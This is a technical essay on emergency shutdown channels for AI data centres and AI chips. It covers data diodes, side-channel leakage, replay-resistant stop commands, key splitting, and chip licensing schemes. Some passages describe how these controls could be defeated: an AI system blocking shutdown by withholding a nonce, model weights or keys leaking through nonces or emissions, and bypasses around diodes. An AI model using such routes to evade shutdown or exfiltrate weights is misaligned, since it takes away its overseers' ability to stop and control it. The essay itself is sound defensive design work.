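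The antenna and radio receiver would therefore have to stand outside the shield. An optical fibre could carry the received bits through the wall to a detector inside. A copper wire might pick up stray electrical signals and carry them out, but a glass fibre would not, because glass doesn't conduct electricity. This layout is an inference from the draft's rules, not a proposal by the SL5 Task Force.

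This design would enforce the one-way direction twice, since the outer receiver would have no radio transmitter and the inner end of the fibre would have no light source. But anyone who reached the equipment outside could send their own data down the fibre, so the signature check would have to happen inside the shield. The draft requires that openings for power and cooling leave the perimeter intact, and the opening for the fibre would need the same care. The operator would also need an exemption from the draft's ban on external network connections.

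### Ways around a diode

A diode makes only its own link one-way, so another connection between the same computers can easily create a return path. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers through a diode, but also with an ordinary network cable so that one could control the other during the tests. Both computers were on the campus network as well. These extra connections did no harm in an experiment about lost packets, but in a data centre either one would have made the diode pointless.

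The diode may need a connection for maintenance. A commercial product often has a small computer on each side, with a port that administrators use to change settings and install updates. If they plug both ports into the same network, data can leave the building through those ports without crossing the diode. A server's management controller can create the same kind of bypass. A shutdown receiver has a single fixed job, so its designer could leave out the management port and have staff replace the unit when it needs changing.

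Someone may also add a second diode that points outward, because the key-holder will want to know that the shutdown command arrived. Owl Cyber Defense, which makes diodes, says customers can pair them for limited two-way communication. Each diode would still work as certified, but together they would form a two-way link.

According to GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, diodes make incoming and outgoing data use separate paths, so it is much harder for an attacker to break in and take information out by the same route. A second diode facing the other way provides a return path, so an inspector has to check all the connections around a diode as well as the device and its certificate.

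GCSB also recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change can be a sign of an attack. Such monitoring is unusually easy for a shutdown channel, because the channel should carry only stop commands of a known length and perhaps regular test messages, so any other traffic is suspicious.

Attacks can also travel in the permitted direction, and a diode's hardware offers no protection against them. *CVE-2022-47526*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a software flaw in a commercial product, Fox DataDiode, that let a remote attacker run programs on the receiving computer. *CVE-2024-6445* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw of the same type in another product, DataDiodeX.

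NCSC stresses that a diode ensures only that data flows one way. When untrusted data passes through a diode to software that makes it safe, NCSC wants hardware to check the data's structure first, in case the software has flaws. This is difficult for most data, but a simple circuit could check a stop command with a fixed length and fixed fields.

### Unintended emissions

Computers give off radio waves, sound and vibration, and their power use varies slightly. Malicious software can use some of these effects to send data, even from a machine with no outward connection. Most radio receivers also give off radio waves, because they contain a tuning oscillator that leaks a little of its signal.

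MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how to limit such leaks. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper considers an international agreement under which inspectors monitor the network cables of a data centre that belongs to a country they don't trust. The monitoring is useful only if the country cannot smuggle data past it. In one experiment the paper cites, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to leak.

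MIRI proposes several layers of defence. Metal enclosures, filters on power lines and breaks in pipes weaken any outgoing signal. Jammers add noise that the sender cannot predict, and sensors monitor for signals that shouldn't be there. Inspectors arrive unannounced to look for hidden equipment, and may take some machines apart.

The layers reinforce one another because of the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate C at which a channel can carry information:

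C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the width of the frequency band, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Enclosures and filters reduce S, jammers increase N, and a sender must keep S low to avoid detection by sensors. To limit a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal roughly one and a half million times weaker than the noise. Tests suggest that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold over a wide range of frequencies. This would be harder to achieve in an AI data centre, because its enclosures need openings for cables and large amounts of cooling air.

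MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and the price of power filters is especially uncertain. MIRI expects that countries would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design.

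The costs are this low partly because MIRI accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to leak, but a decryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. MIRI also assumes an opponent who loses if inspectors catch them even once. A thief who needs only one success may not care about getting caught afterwards. But a company protecting its own data centre can inspect its machines whenever it likes, which is easier than inspecting another country's.

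MIRI's survey also identifies a weakness in the fibre of an optical diode. Engineers already use long fibres as vibration sensors by sending light into one end and analysing what the glass scatters back. Someone at the outer end of a shutdown fibre might therefore be able to detect vibrations inside the building, even though nothing inside emits light. MIRI expects that purpose-built equipment could extract megabits per second from a fibre this way.

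A converter at the edge of the building would help by turning the incoming light into an electrical signal and then back into light for the last stretch, so that no continuous optical fibre ran from outside to the protected machines. MIRI suggests such converters, under the inspectors' control, for the data cables in its own scenario.

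## Proving a command is genuine when the receiver cannot reply

A one-way link keeps data in, but anyone who reaches its outer end can still send signals through it. Before a shutdown receiver switches anything off, it has to check that the stop command came from the key-holder and that it is fresh, meaning sent for this occasion. A digital signature proves only the first. A recorded command carries the same valid signature as the original, so someone who had recorded last year's stop command could shut the data centre down by sending it again, which security engineers call a replay.

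The usual protection against replayed commands is a nonce, a number used once. The receiver picks a random number r and sends it to the key-holder, who signs the command m together with r and returns the result, Sign(m, r). The receiver rejects a recording of an earlier command because it contains an old r. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses nonces this way for licences that AI chips would need to keep running.

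A receiver with no transmitter cannot send a nonce. Someone at the site could read it off a screen and telephone it to the key-holder, but the stop command would then depend on the site's cooperation. An operator who wanted to keep the site running, or an AI system in control of the building's computers, could prevent every shutdown by withholding the nonce.

The receiver therefore has to check that a command is fresh using something it already holds, such as a count of past commands, the time, or a value a technician stored at installation. In the table, H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number and has no known practical way to be reversed. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key.

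| Method | What the key-holder sends | When the receiver acts | What the receiver must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with a counter | m, c, Sign(m, c) | The signature is valid and c is higher than any number accepted before | A public key, and the last c |
| Signature with a time window | m, t, Sign(m, t) | The signature is valid and t is within Δ of the receiver's clock | A public key, and a correct clock |
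| Delayed key disclosure (TESLA) | m, MAC(Kᵢ, m), and later Kᵢ | The message arrived before the release of Kᵢ, and both the key and the tag check out | A starting key K₀, and a roughly correct clock |
| Hash preimage | x | H(x) equals the stored value h | h |

### Numbering the commands

With a counter, the key-holder signs each command together with a number that goes up every time. The receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted, so after command 7 it rejects a recording of that command or any earlier one, and it accepts command 8 only once. Numbers can be skipped, so the key-holder doesn't need to know which commands arrived.

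Numbering also works well when the sender repeats every command. Every copy carries the same number, so the receiver acts on the first one it gets and ignores the rest, including any that arrive after staff have restarted the equipment. If staff restart it against the key-holder's wishes, the key-holder can shut it down again by sending a new command with the next number.

The receiver has to remember the last number through a power cut, and a shutdown may well cut its own power. If the count went back to zero, every past stop command would become valid again. Petrie's design for chip licences uses one suitable kind of memory, antifuses, which are tiny links in a chip that a high voltage changes permanently. The design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and each circuit would use one antifuse per licence, or about 2,000 for five years of daily licences. A shutdown receiver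 that handled one drill a month would need 60 over the same period. Petrie cautions that an attacker might be able to disable the high voltage, because it comes from outside the protected circuit. A shutdown receiver that cannot record a new number should probably stop the equipment anyway, because otherwise a memory failure would also disable the switch.

A counter shows that a command is new to the receiver, but not that it was sent recently. If an attacker jams command 8 and records it, the receiver's last number is still 7, so the recording stays valid until a later command gets through. The attacker could replay it months after the emergency is over. The key-holder can cancel a lost command by sending a higher-numbered message that only moves the counter forward. That message must be signed too, or anyone could forge one to cancel genuine commands.

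Someone who stole the signing key could cause a false stop and could also block genuine stop commands. If the thief sent a command with the highest number the counter can hold, the key-holder would have no higher number to use, and the next genuine stop command would fail. A designer can prevent this with a very large counter and a limit on how far it may jump at once.

### Checking the time

A timestamp prevents the replay of old recordings. The key-holder signs the command together with the current time t, and the receiver rejects it if t differs from its own clock by more than a permitted window Δ. The receiver would still accept a recording replayed within that window, so it also needs a counter or a list of recent commands.

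The receiver rejects genuine stop commands if its clock is wrong by more than Δ, and because it cannot reply, the key-holder gets no error message. Anyone who can set the clock can therefore disable the switch. Turning the clock back also makes recordings of old commands valid again.

The receiver could avoid outside time signals by using its own clock and accepting timestamps within a wide window. A quartz clock accurate to 20 parts per million drifts by up to about ten and a half minutes a year, so with a one-hour window the clock could run for more than five years without adjustment. A flat battery would still reset it. A sensible compromise is to use the counter as the main test and the timestamp as a generous expiry date, which the receiver ignores if it detects that its clock has failed.

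An expiry date prevents a pointless late shutdown, but it does not help stop the AI system during an emergency. If an attacker delays a stop command until it expires, the system keeps running.

### Releasing the key afterwards

TESLA, which Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti, Doug Tygar and Dawn Song published in 2000, was designed for broadcasts to many receivers. Signing every packet of a broadcast takes a lot of computing, whereas a message authentication code (MAC) is quick to calculate. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If every receiver held the secret key, an attacker who extracted it from one receiver could forge commands for all of them.

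TESLA solves this by releasing each key only after a forger can no longer use it. The sender divides time into intervals and gives each its own key. It picks the last key at random and calculates the others backwards, with Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ). The receiver starts with K₀. During interval i, the sender attaches MAC(Kᵢ, m) to its message, and it publishes Kᵢ a few intervals later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, hashes the key repeatedly to check that it leads back to K₀, and then checks the MAC. If some keys are lost, the receiver can calculate them from any later key.

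The scheme is secure only if the receiver can verify that a message arrived before its key became public. If the receiver's clock runs too far behind, an attacker can take a published key, make a valid tag for a forged command and pass it off as an earlier message. The receiver also cannot act until it has the key, and an attacker can try to fill its memory with junk messages in the meantime.

TESLA is the weakest of the four candidates for a shutdown channel. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites use a version of it, which suits them because they broadcast constantly to huge numbers of receivers. A shutdown channel sends only a handful of commands a year, so the computing that TESLA saves hardly matters, while the delay and the dependence on a clock remain.

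### A number that only the key-holder knows

A hash preimage is simpler than any of these. At installation, the key-holder picks a random 256-bit number x and calculates h = H(x) with a hash function such as SHA-256. A technician stores h in the receiver. To stop the data centre, the key-holder sends x. The receiver hashes whatever arrives and stops the equipment if the result equals h.

The receiver holds no secret. Someone who opens it and reads the hash h can't work out x, and a random 256-bit number has too many possible values to guess. The receiver needs no clock, and its circuit only has to calculate a hash and compare two numbers.

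The first use reveals x to anyone who is listening. Replaying x does nothing while the data centre is off, but after a restart an attacker can use it to shut the data centre down again, as often as they like. The receiver therefore needs a new h before the equipment restarts.

It is safer if the receiver can move on to a new value of h without being opened. A technician could install the new value by hand, but someone who can replace h can also enter a value that the key-holder's number doesn't match, which would quietly disable the switch.

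### A chain of numbers

Leslie Lamport published a way to do this in 1981, for computer passwords. The key-holder picks a random number x₁₀₀₀ and hashes it again and again:

x₉₉₉ = H(x₁₀₀₀), x₉₉₈ = H(x₉₉₉), and so on down to x₀ = H(x₁)

The receiver stores only x₀. For the first stop, the key-holder sends x₁. The receiver checks that H(x₁) equals x₀, stops the equipment and replaces x₀ with x₁. A replay of x₁ now fails, because its hash no longer matches the stored value. The next stop uses x₂, and the chain lasts for 1,000 uses. Nobody who has seen x₁ can work out x₂, because that would mean reversing the hash function.

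If x₁ never arrives, the key-holder can send x₂. The receiver hashes it once, finds no match, then hashes it again and gets x₀. The designer has to limit how many times the receiver hashes a value, as with a counter, because otherwise a thief who had stolen the chain could send x₁₀₀₀ and use up all the values at once. An attacker who has blocked and recorded x₁ can still use it until the receiver accepts a later value.

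Each drill uses up a value, and if the receiver misses the drill, anyone who recorded the value can later use it to cause a real shutdown. If two data centres share a chain, a value that stops one will also stop the other. Each site should therefore have its own chain for stops and another for drills, with the drill chain connected only to a test indicator. A drill on that chain tests the link and the receiver, but the operator still has to test the connection to the power equipment, which uses up a value from the stop chain.

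A chain's main limitation is that its values carry no instructions, so the key-holder needs a chain for each rack to stop racks separately. A signed command can name the equipment it applies to, so one signing key can cover any number of racks and buildings. A signature with a counter is the more flexible choice where the link can easily carry a few hundred bits.

Hash chains have an advantage if someone builds a large quantum computer. Srinivasan and Vasu note that elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual basis for short signatures, would offer no security against one. Its replacements have longer signatures. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US government standardised in 2024, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, or about 19,000 bits, compared with 512 bits for a typical elliptic-curve signature. A quantum computer would in theory make a 256-bit preimage easier to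 guess, but guessing one would still be far from feasible.

Petrie recommends building several algorithms into each chip, so that a flaw in one doesn't unlock the whole chip. A shutdown receiver could likewise support both a signature and a hash chain, but its designer would have to choose whether to accept either one or require both. If either is enough, an attacker who breaks one can cause a false stop. Requiring both avoids this, but then a fault in one can block a genuine stop. For an emergency switch, accepting either seems better, as long as the operator can tolerate an occasional false stop.

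### A hash chain sent through the power grid

*Ripples in the Pond* (Götte, Katzir and Scheuermann, 2022) describes an emergency channel of this kind. It is designed for an attack in which someone has taken over large numbers of smart meters or networked appliances and is using them to destabilise the electricity grid. A "safety reset" would disable the devices' network connections and reset their control functions, even during the attack.

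A utility sends the command through the power grid by switching a very large load on and off. This slightly changes the frequency of the alternating current, which every device on the grid can measure. Götte's slides for ACSAC, the security conference where the paper appeared, describe a reset controller that bypasses the device's existing software and loads a trusted copy with the network interfaces switched off. The controller stores the last value of a hash chain, and the authority triggers the reset by revealing the value before it.

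In the experiments, the channel took 7.5 seconds to send each bit and about 15 minutes to send a complete command, so a command was about 120 bits long. At the same speed, a 600-bit signed command would take 75 minutes, and an ML-DSA signature about 40 hours. The researchers tested a prototype in a smart meter with simulated grid voltages.

Götte and colleagues had homes and businesses in mind, but the same signal would reach a data centre's grid connection. An attacker couldn't block it by cutting a data cable or jamming a radio. But switching to backup generators would cut the building off from the signal, so it would work better as a second channel than as the only one.

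### Splitting the key

Every method so far relies on a secret, either a signing key or the numbers in a hash chain. If one person holds it, anyone who steals it can send a false stop, and a lost phone or a hospital stay can prevent that person from sending a real one. A group can hold the secret instead, with a minimum number of members having to agree before it is used. Petrie suggests such a quorum as protection against key theft.

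In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret. To let any three of five members recover a secret x, the key-holder chooses a curve f(z) = x + az + bz², where a and b are random, and does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. Each member receives one of the values f(1) to f(5). Any three points determine the curve and therefore x, which is f(0). Two points fit every possible value of x equally well, so two members together learn nothing about it.

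Shamir's method is vulnerable when the shares are combined, because one computer briefly holds the whole secret. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting three members jointly produce a signature without ever assembling the key. Alternatively, the receiver could store five hashes, one for each member's secret number, and trigger the shutdown after receiving three of those numbers. This requires sending 768 bits instead of 256, but no outside computer has to combine anything.

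The benefit depends on how many members have to agree. If each of five members is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are available is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.9, this comes to 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or 99.1%. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls at least three members, which is about one in 100,000 if each is compromised with probability 1%. The table applies the same calculation to other thresholds. The 90% and 1% figures are illustrative.

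| Members who must agree | Chance that a genuine order can go out | Chance that an attacker can send a false one |
|---|---|---|
| A single key-holder | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring three of five key-holders makes false orders rarer and availability higher than relying on a single key-holder. Requiring four makes false orders much rarer still, but availability falls almost to the level of a single key-holder. If all five are required, the order fails two times in five.

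Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Five people who work for one company may all be on the same flight or rely on the same phone network, and they may keep their shares on the same model of security device. If a single flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing all five shares, the chance of a false order is also about one in a thousand, a hundred times the figure in the table. An AI system capable enough to need stopping might also cause an outage that cuts off everyone. A 1% chance of such an outage, from any cause, would lower the availability of a genuine order from 99.1% to about 98.2%.

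The key-holders should therefore differ in employer, location and equipment, although who they should be is also a political question. Petrie also proposes backing up the keys in several places and using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't affect every chip. The same precautions make sense for stop commands, because if the key-holders lose their key, the data centre keeps running and the shutdown switch no longer works.

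### European radio ripple control

Central Europe already has a large one-way radio system for switching off electrical equipment. Ripple control began over a century ago, when utilities started sending slow signals along power lines to switch electricity meters between tariffs. A radio version followed around 1990. The company EFR runs three powerful longwave transmitters that broadcast commands for about 300 customers, mostly energy companies. The receivers switch street lamps, heat pumps, solar installations and wind farms in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia.

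In *BlinkenCity*, a talk at a hacker conference in Hamburg, Bräunlein and Melette (2024) showed that the receivers act on switching commands without any proof of who sent them. They bought used receivers and worked out the message formats from recordings, technical standards and public documents. They could then switch the receivers at will in their laboratory, and disconnected a small working solar installation by holding a cheap handheld device close to its receiver.

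They found that the transmitters broadcast the time every few seconds without any protection against forgery or replay, and that receivers set their clocks by it. A false time signal can therefore trigger any action a receiver has scheduled. If a shutdown receiver set its clock this way and checked timestamps on signed commands, an attacker could defeat the check by changing the clock first.

Bräunlein and Melette estimated that the system controls up to 40 gigawatts of solar and wind generation and 20 gigawatts of demand in Germany, where demand peaks at about 70 gigawatts. They pieced these figures together from public registers and company statements, and the figure for wind is particularly uncertain. According to Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), an edited transcript of their talk, a sudden imbalance of 18 gigawatts could in theory trigger automatic power cuts across Europe. Albert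 Moser, a professor at RWTH Aachen University, told *Der Spiegel* that an attack of the size Bräunlein and Melette described could cause the first Europe-wide blackout. The two researchers stressed that they were not grid experts, and that drowning out the official transmitters over a large area would be difficult. They thought a hostile state would be more likely to break into EFR's own systems or transmitter sites.

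A signature can protect against a hijacked transmitter only if the energy company signs the command before handing it to EFR. If EFR's computers added the signature, an intruder there could get forged commands signed too. Likewise, if a shutdown channel uses a commercial satellite or a telephone company's fibre, the key-holder should sign the command before passing it to the carrier, which should never hold the key.

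Positive Security reports that EFR already knew about the problem, which university researchers had identified in 2013. By 2015 EFR had developed an encrypted version, but no customer was willing to pay for it and EFR never deployed it. Encryption alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can replay an encrypted command without decrypting it.

After the researchers reported their findings in September 2024, EFR told its customers to stop using the receivers for very large power plants. The researchers say it also threatened them with legal action over the talk. EFR's lawyers had conceded in a letter that an attack was possible with many suitable transmitters more than 200 metres high, but on the day of the talk EFR publicly denied that the scenario was possible.

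Germany is introducing a successor that controls equipment through smart meters over a two-way encrypted connection. Deployment began in January 2025 and should take about seven years, but the largest power plants won't start switching until 2028. Bräunlein and Melette asked regulators to begin with those plants, because a few hundred of them account for most of the risk.

The successor checks who sent a command, but it doesn't always check how old it is. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in some configurations, an attacker on the network could hold back a genuine command for up to about 48 hours and the equipment would still carry it out. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. TLS exchanges nonces when a session begins to prove that the session is fresh, but it doesn't limit the age of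 the messages that follow, and the German rules allow a session to last 48 hours.

The attacker cannot read or alter the commands and has to guess which packets matter from their size and timing. Stoll and colleagues confirmed the delays on laboratory hardware. They calculate that delaying commands to several hundred thousand devices at once could seriously disturb the grid, but they are unsure whether an attacker could learn enough to do so at that scale. Their proposed remedies include shorter sessions and a TLS extension that would limit the age of a message. Even a link with a return path therefore needs an explicit check on each command's age, so a designer loses less by giving up that path than it might seem.

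### Rocket flight termination

Rocket ranges have relied on remote stop commands for decades. If a rocket strays from its safe path, a safety officer on the ground can send a radio command to receivers on board, which shut down the engines or set off explosive charges. US launch rules have long required this system to work independently of the rocket's other systems. The receivers have their own batteries and are separate from telemetry, the measurements that the rocket transmits to the ground. Telemetry usually includes the receivers' signal strength and whether they are ready, but the stop command still works if the telemetry transmitter fails.

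Flight termination commands have become harder to forge. Basic receivers respond to a combination of audio tones, which anyone with a suitable transmitter could imitate. More secure receivers require a secret sequence of tones that the launch range sets for the mission. A newer digital standard, the Enhanced Flight Termination System, encrypts the commands.

Replay is a much smaller problem for a rocket than for a data centre. A flight lasts minutes, a receiver stops its vehicle at most once, and the range can change the codes before the next launch. A data centre has to restart after every drill and false alarm, often with the same receiver for years, so the receiver needs a counter or a hash chain to reject old commands.

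## A command to stop or a permission to continue

Signatures and counters help a receiver to trust a stop command, but if someone jams the radio signal or cuts the fibre, the command never arrives and the equipment keeps running. A key-holder can avoid this problem by regularly sending a licence, which is a signed and limited permission to run, instead of relying on a stop command. The equipment stops if its licence runs out before a new one arrives. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

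With this default, jamming no longer keeps the equipment running, but a broken antenna could stop lawful work.

| What happens | With a stop command | With a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The key-holder decides to stop the equipment | It stops within seconds | It stops when the current licence runs out |
| An attacker blocks the channel | It keeps running | It stops when the current licence runs out |
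| The channel breaks by accident | It keeps running, but nobody can stop it remotely | It stops if the repair takes too long |
| The key-holder loses the key | It keeps running, but nobody can stop it remotely | It stops, and nobody can restart it |
| A thief steals the key | The thief can stop it | The thief can keep it running |

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that a lapsing licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal. Their argument is strongest for chips stolen or smuggled to an unknown place. In a known data centre, inspectors can guard the receiver and its cables, which makes a stop command harder to block. But they can't prevent someone outside the fence from jamming a radio signal.

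### The proposals of 2024

The idea of licensing AI chips developed largely around US export controls, which restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed putting a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had an up-to-date operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS found that current chips already had some of the necessary parts, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add the rest, mainly protection against tampering.

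RAND researchers published a similar proposal, "offline licensing", the same month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter measures the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance is used up. The meter could count calculations, energy, data transfers or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

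A throttle that only slows the chip would be a poor emergency switch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that RAND's scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips could still do the work of 1,000 at full speed. The slowdown might be enough to enforce a ban on training large models, but a dangerous system that already existed could keep running slowly.

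Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest a different way to reduce the disruption when a licence lapses. Chips without a licence could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always allows certain uses, such as working on very small groups of chips or running models that authorities have approved. This would limit the key-holder's power over the owner. But the dangerous system might be one of the approved models, and Petrie and colleagues concede that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge only long after its release.

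In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Each licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number, all signed by the regulator. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for that chip, and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than the last one it used. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero.

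Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz would use them up in just under seven days. The licence would last twice as long on a chip running at half that speed, because cycles measure work rather than time.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that deployment might be possible within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 chip had the required security features. One uncertainty was how much memory a chip would have for recording used licences. It might have only tens or hundreds of spare one-time fuses, so Petrie suggested making each licence larger. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, it could accept one licence every 18 days over five years. A key-holder who withdrew permission might then have to wait up to 18 days for the withdrawal to take effect.

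### Thousands of switches on each chip

An attacker has only one lock to break if the lock is in firmware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie proposed building thousands of locks into each chip. Each lock is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a function the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right according to the first digit of an address. An error in even one part of the chip can ruin the whole calculation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

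Every block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the key-holder, probably through the owner's computers.
3. The key-holder signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
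5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic again.

The random numbers come from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing, which needs only about 70 transistors. A repeated nonce would let an owner reuse an old licence, but Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. These assumptions give 3.65 trillion licences, a tenth of the paper's total, so the chance is even smaller than Petrie states.

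The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. It needs just under 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip.

Petrie designed the blocks to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and is willing to attack them openly. The table summarises the attacks Petrie considers.

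| Attack | How it would work | Petrie's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | The owner gives the chip an old licence again | Use a new nonce for every licence |
| Avoiding the blocks | A program uses only circuits that no block controls | Check the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path |
| Glitching | A voltage spike or laser pulse makes a circuit skip a check | Use thousands of separate blocks, vary the timing of their checks, and reset the allowance if a detector notices a glitch |
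| Editing the circuit | Someone alters the finished chip with a beam of ions | Make the parts too small for most such tools, and put security circuits so close to essential ones that a slip would break the chip |
| Extracting secrets | Someone probes the chip or measures its power use and emissions | Store only public keys, which can check licences but not make them |
| Tampering during manufacture | Someone hides a bypass in the design | Audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips |
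| Breaking the cryptography | A mathematical flaw or a quantum computer lets someone forge licences | Mix several algorithms, and include blocks that use no cryptography |
| Destroying the keys | Nobody can issue licences, so every chip stops for good | Keep encrypted backups in several places |
| Stealing the keys | The thief issues unlimited licences | Require several parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches of chips |
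| Cutting the connection | Chips can't obtain new licences | Make licences last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup |

Having thousands of blocks helps most against glitching and circuit editing, because the attacker has to succeed thousands of times on every chip. It doesn't help against an attack that defeats every block at once, such as one that uses a stolen key or a flaw in the algorithm.

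To guard against such a flaw, Petrie sketches one kind of block that holds 10,000 secret bits and uses no cryptography. The nonce would specify 50 of those bits, and a valid licence would have to contain them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would still have to guess about 25 bits of the next answer. Guessing them would take about a year with a one-second delay between attempts.

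Nobody has built such a chip. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as needing research and development, the second-lowest of four readiness levels, which covers technically plausible ideas that lack a working prototype. Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full-chip kill switches because not every threat requires a complete halt and a shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. Petrie's design also requires the cooperation of the leading chip designers, and Nvidia publicly opposes building off-switches into its chips.

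### What the nonces could carry

Petrie's blocks can't use a one-way channel because their nonces have to leave the building. Petrie acknowledges that sending them out requires about 10 kilobytes of data and may raise concerns about exfiltration, especially in sealed data centres. A single chip produces a similar amount in one round of licensing, since 1,000 nonces of 128 bits each add up to 16 kilobytes.

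The total for a large data centre is much higher. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two nonces per block per day, each chip sends out 32 kilobytes a day. If the data centre has 100,000 chips, together they send out 3.2 gigabytes a day, enough to carry out a 1-terabyte model in about 312 days. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would take about a month. If the thief had compressed the model 100-fold, it would take just over three days with 1,000 blocks per chip. These are calculations from Petrie's figures, not results in the paper.

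Inspectors couldn't find stolen data by examining the nonces. Well-encrypted data looks random, so a piece of an encrypted model looks just like a genuine nonce.

The calculation gives the most data that the nonces could carry, and a thief who controlled only the software would find it hard to use all of that capacity. If malicious software replaced a nonce with stolen data, the key-holder would sign the stolen data, the returned licence wouldn't match the block's original nonce, and the block would eventually halt. A thief willing to let 1% of the chips halt would need about 85 years to steal an uncompressed 1-terabyte model, if the key-holder refused extra requests. To use the full capacity without stopping any chips, the thief would need altered blocks that turned stolen data into nonces and then accepted the matching licences. Petrie lists preventing secret exfiltration through the blocks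 as a security goal, but notes that random number generators are difficult to verify.

Stealing a decryption key would be much easier. Two nonces can hold a 256-bit key, so the thief would only have to make two blocks miss one licence each. At worst, one chip in 100,000 would stop working for a while.

Extending Petrie's design with a Merkle tree, a standard technique, could shrink the outgoing traffic. The data centre would hash its nonces in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single 256-bit number remained. The key-holder would sign that number, and each block would receive the signature and the 27 hashes connecting its own nonce to the signed number. For 100 million blocks, this would cut the outgoing data from 1.6 gigabytes to 32 bytes per round. But a decryption key is also 32 bytes, so even this much traffic could leak one. The key-holder would also no longer see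 how many chips it was licensing, so an owner could slip in nonces from smuggled chips.

Some other licensing schemes need a return path. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that periodically send out certificates and lose some of their functions if no confirmation comes back. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), licensing can work even in sealed data centres, because people can carry the requests by hand. This removes the live connection but still leaves a return path, since a courier who takes nonces out on a drive could also carry out stolen data.

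### A licence that only travels inward

Petrie's paper includes a variant of the security block that has no random number generator and instead forms each nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. Petrie suggests this as a precaution against faulty or rigged random number generators. But it makes the next nonce predictable, so a key-holder with a list of all the blocks could sign the next licence without receiving anything from the chip. Petrie does not propose using the variant over a one-way channel; that possibility is an inference from the design.

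Petrie's 2024 firmware design is close to a one-way scheme. Its licences name the chip and carry a rising number, so the key-holder needs to learn each chip's identity only once. The 2024 design is easier to break than the 2025 one but would suit a one-way channel better.

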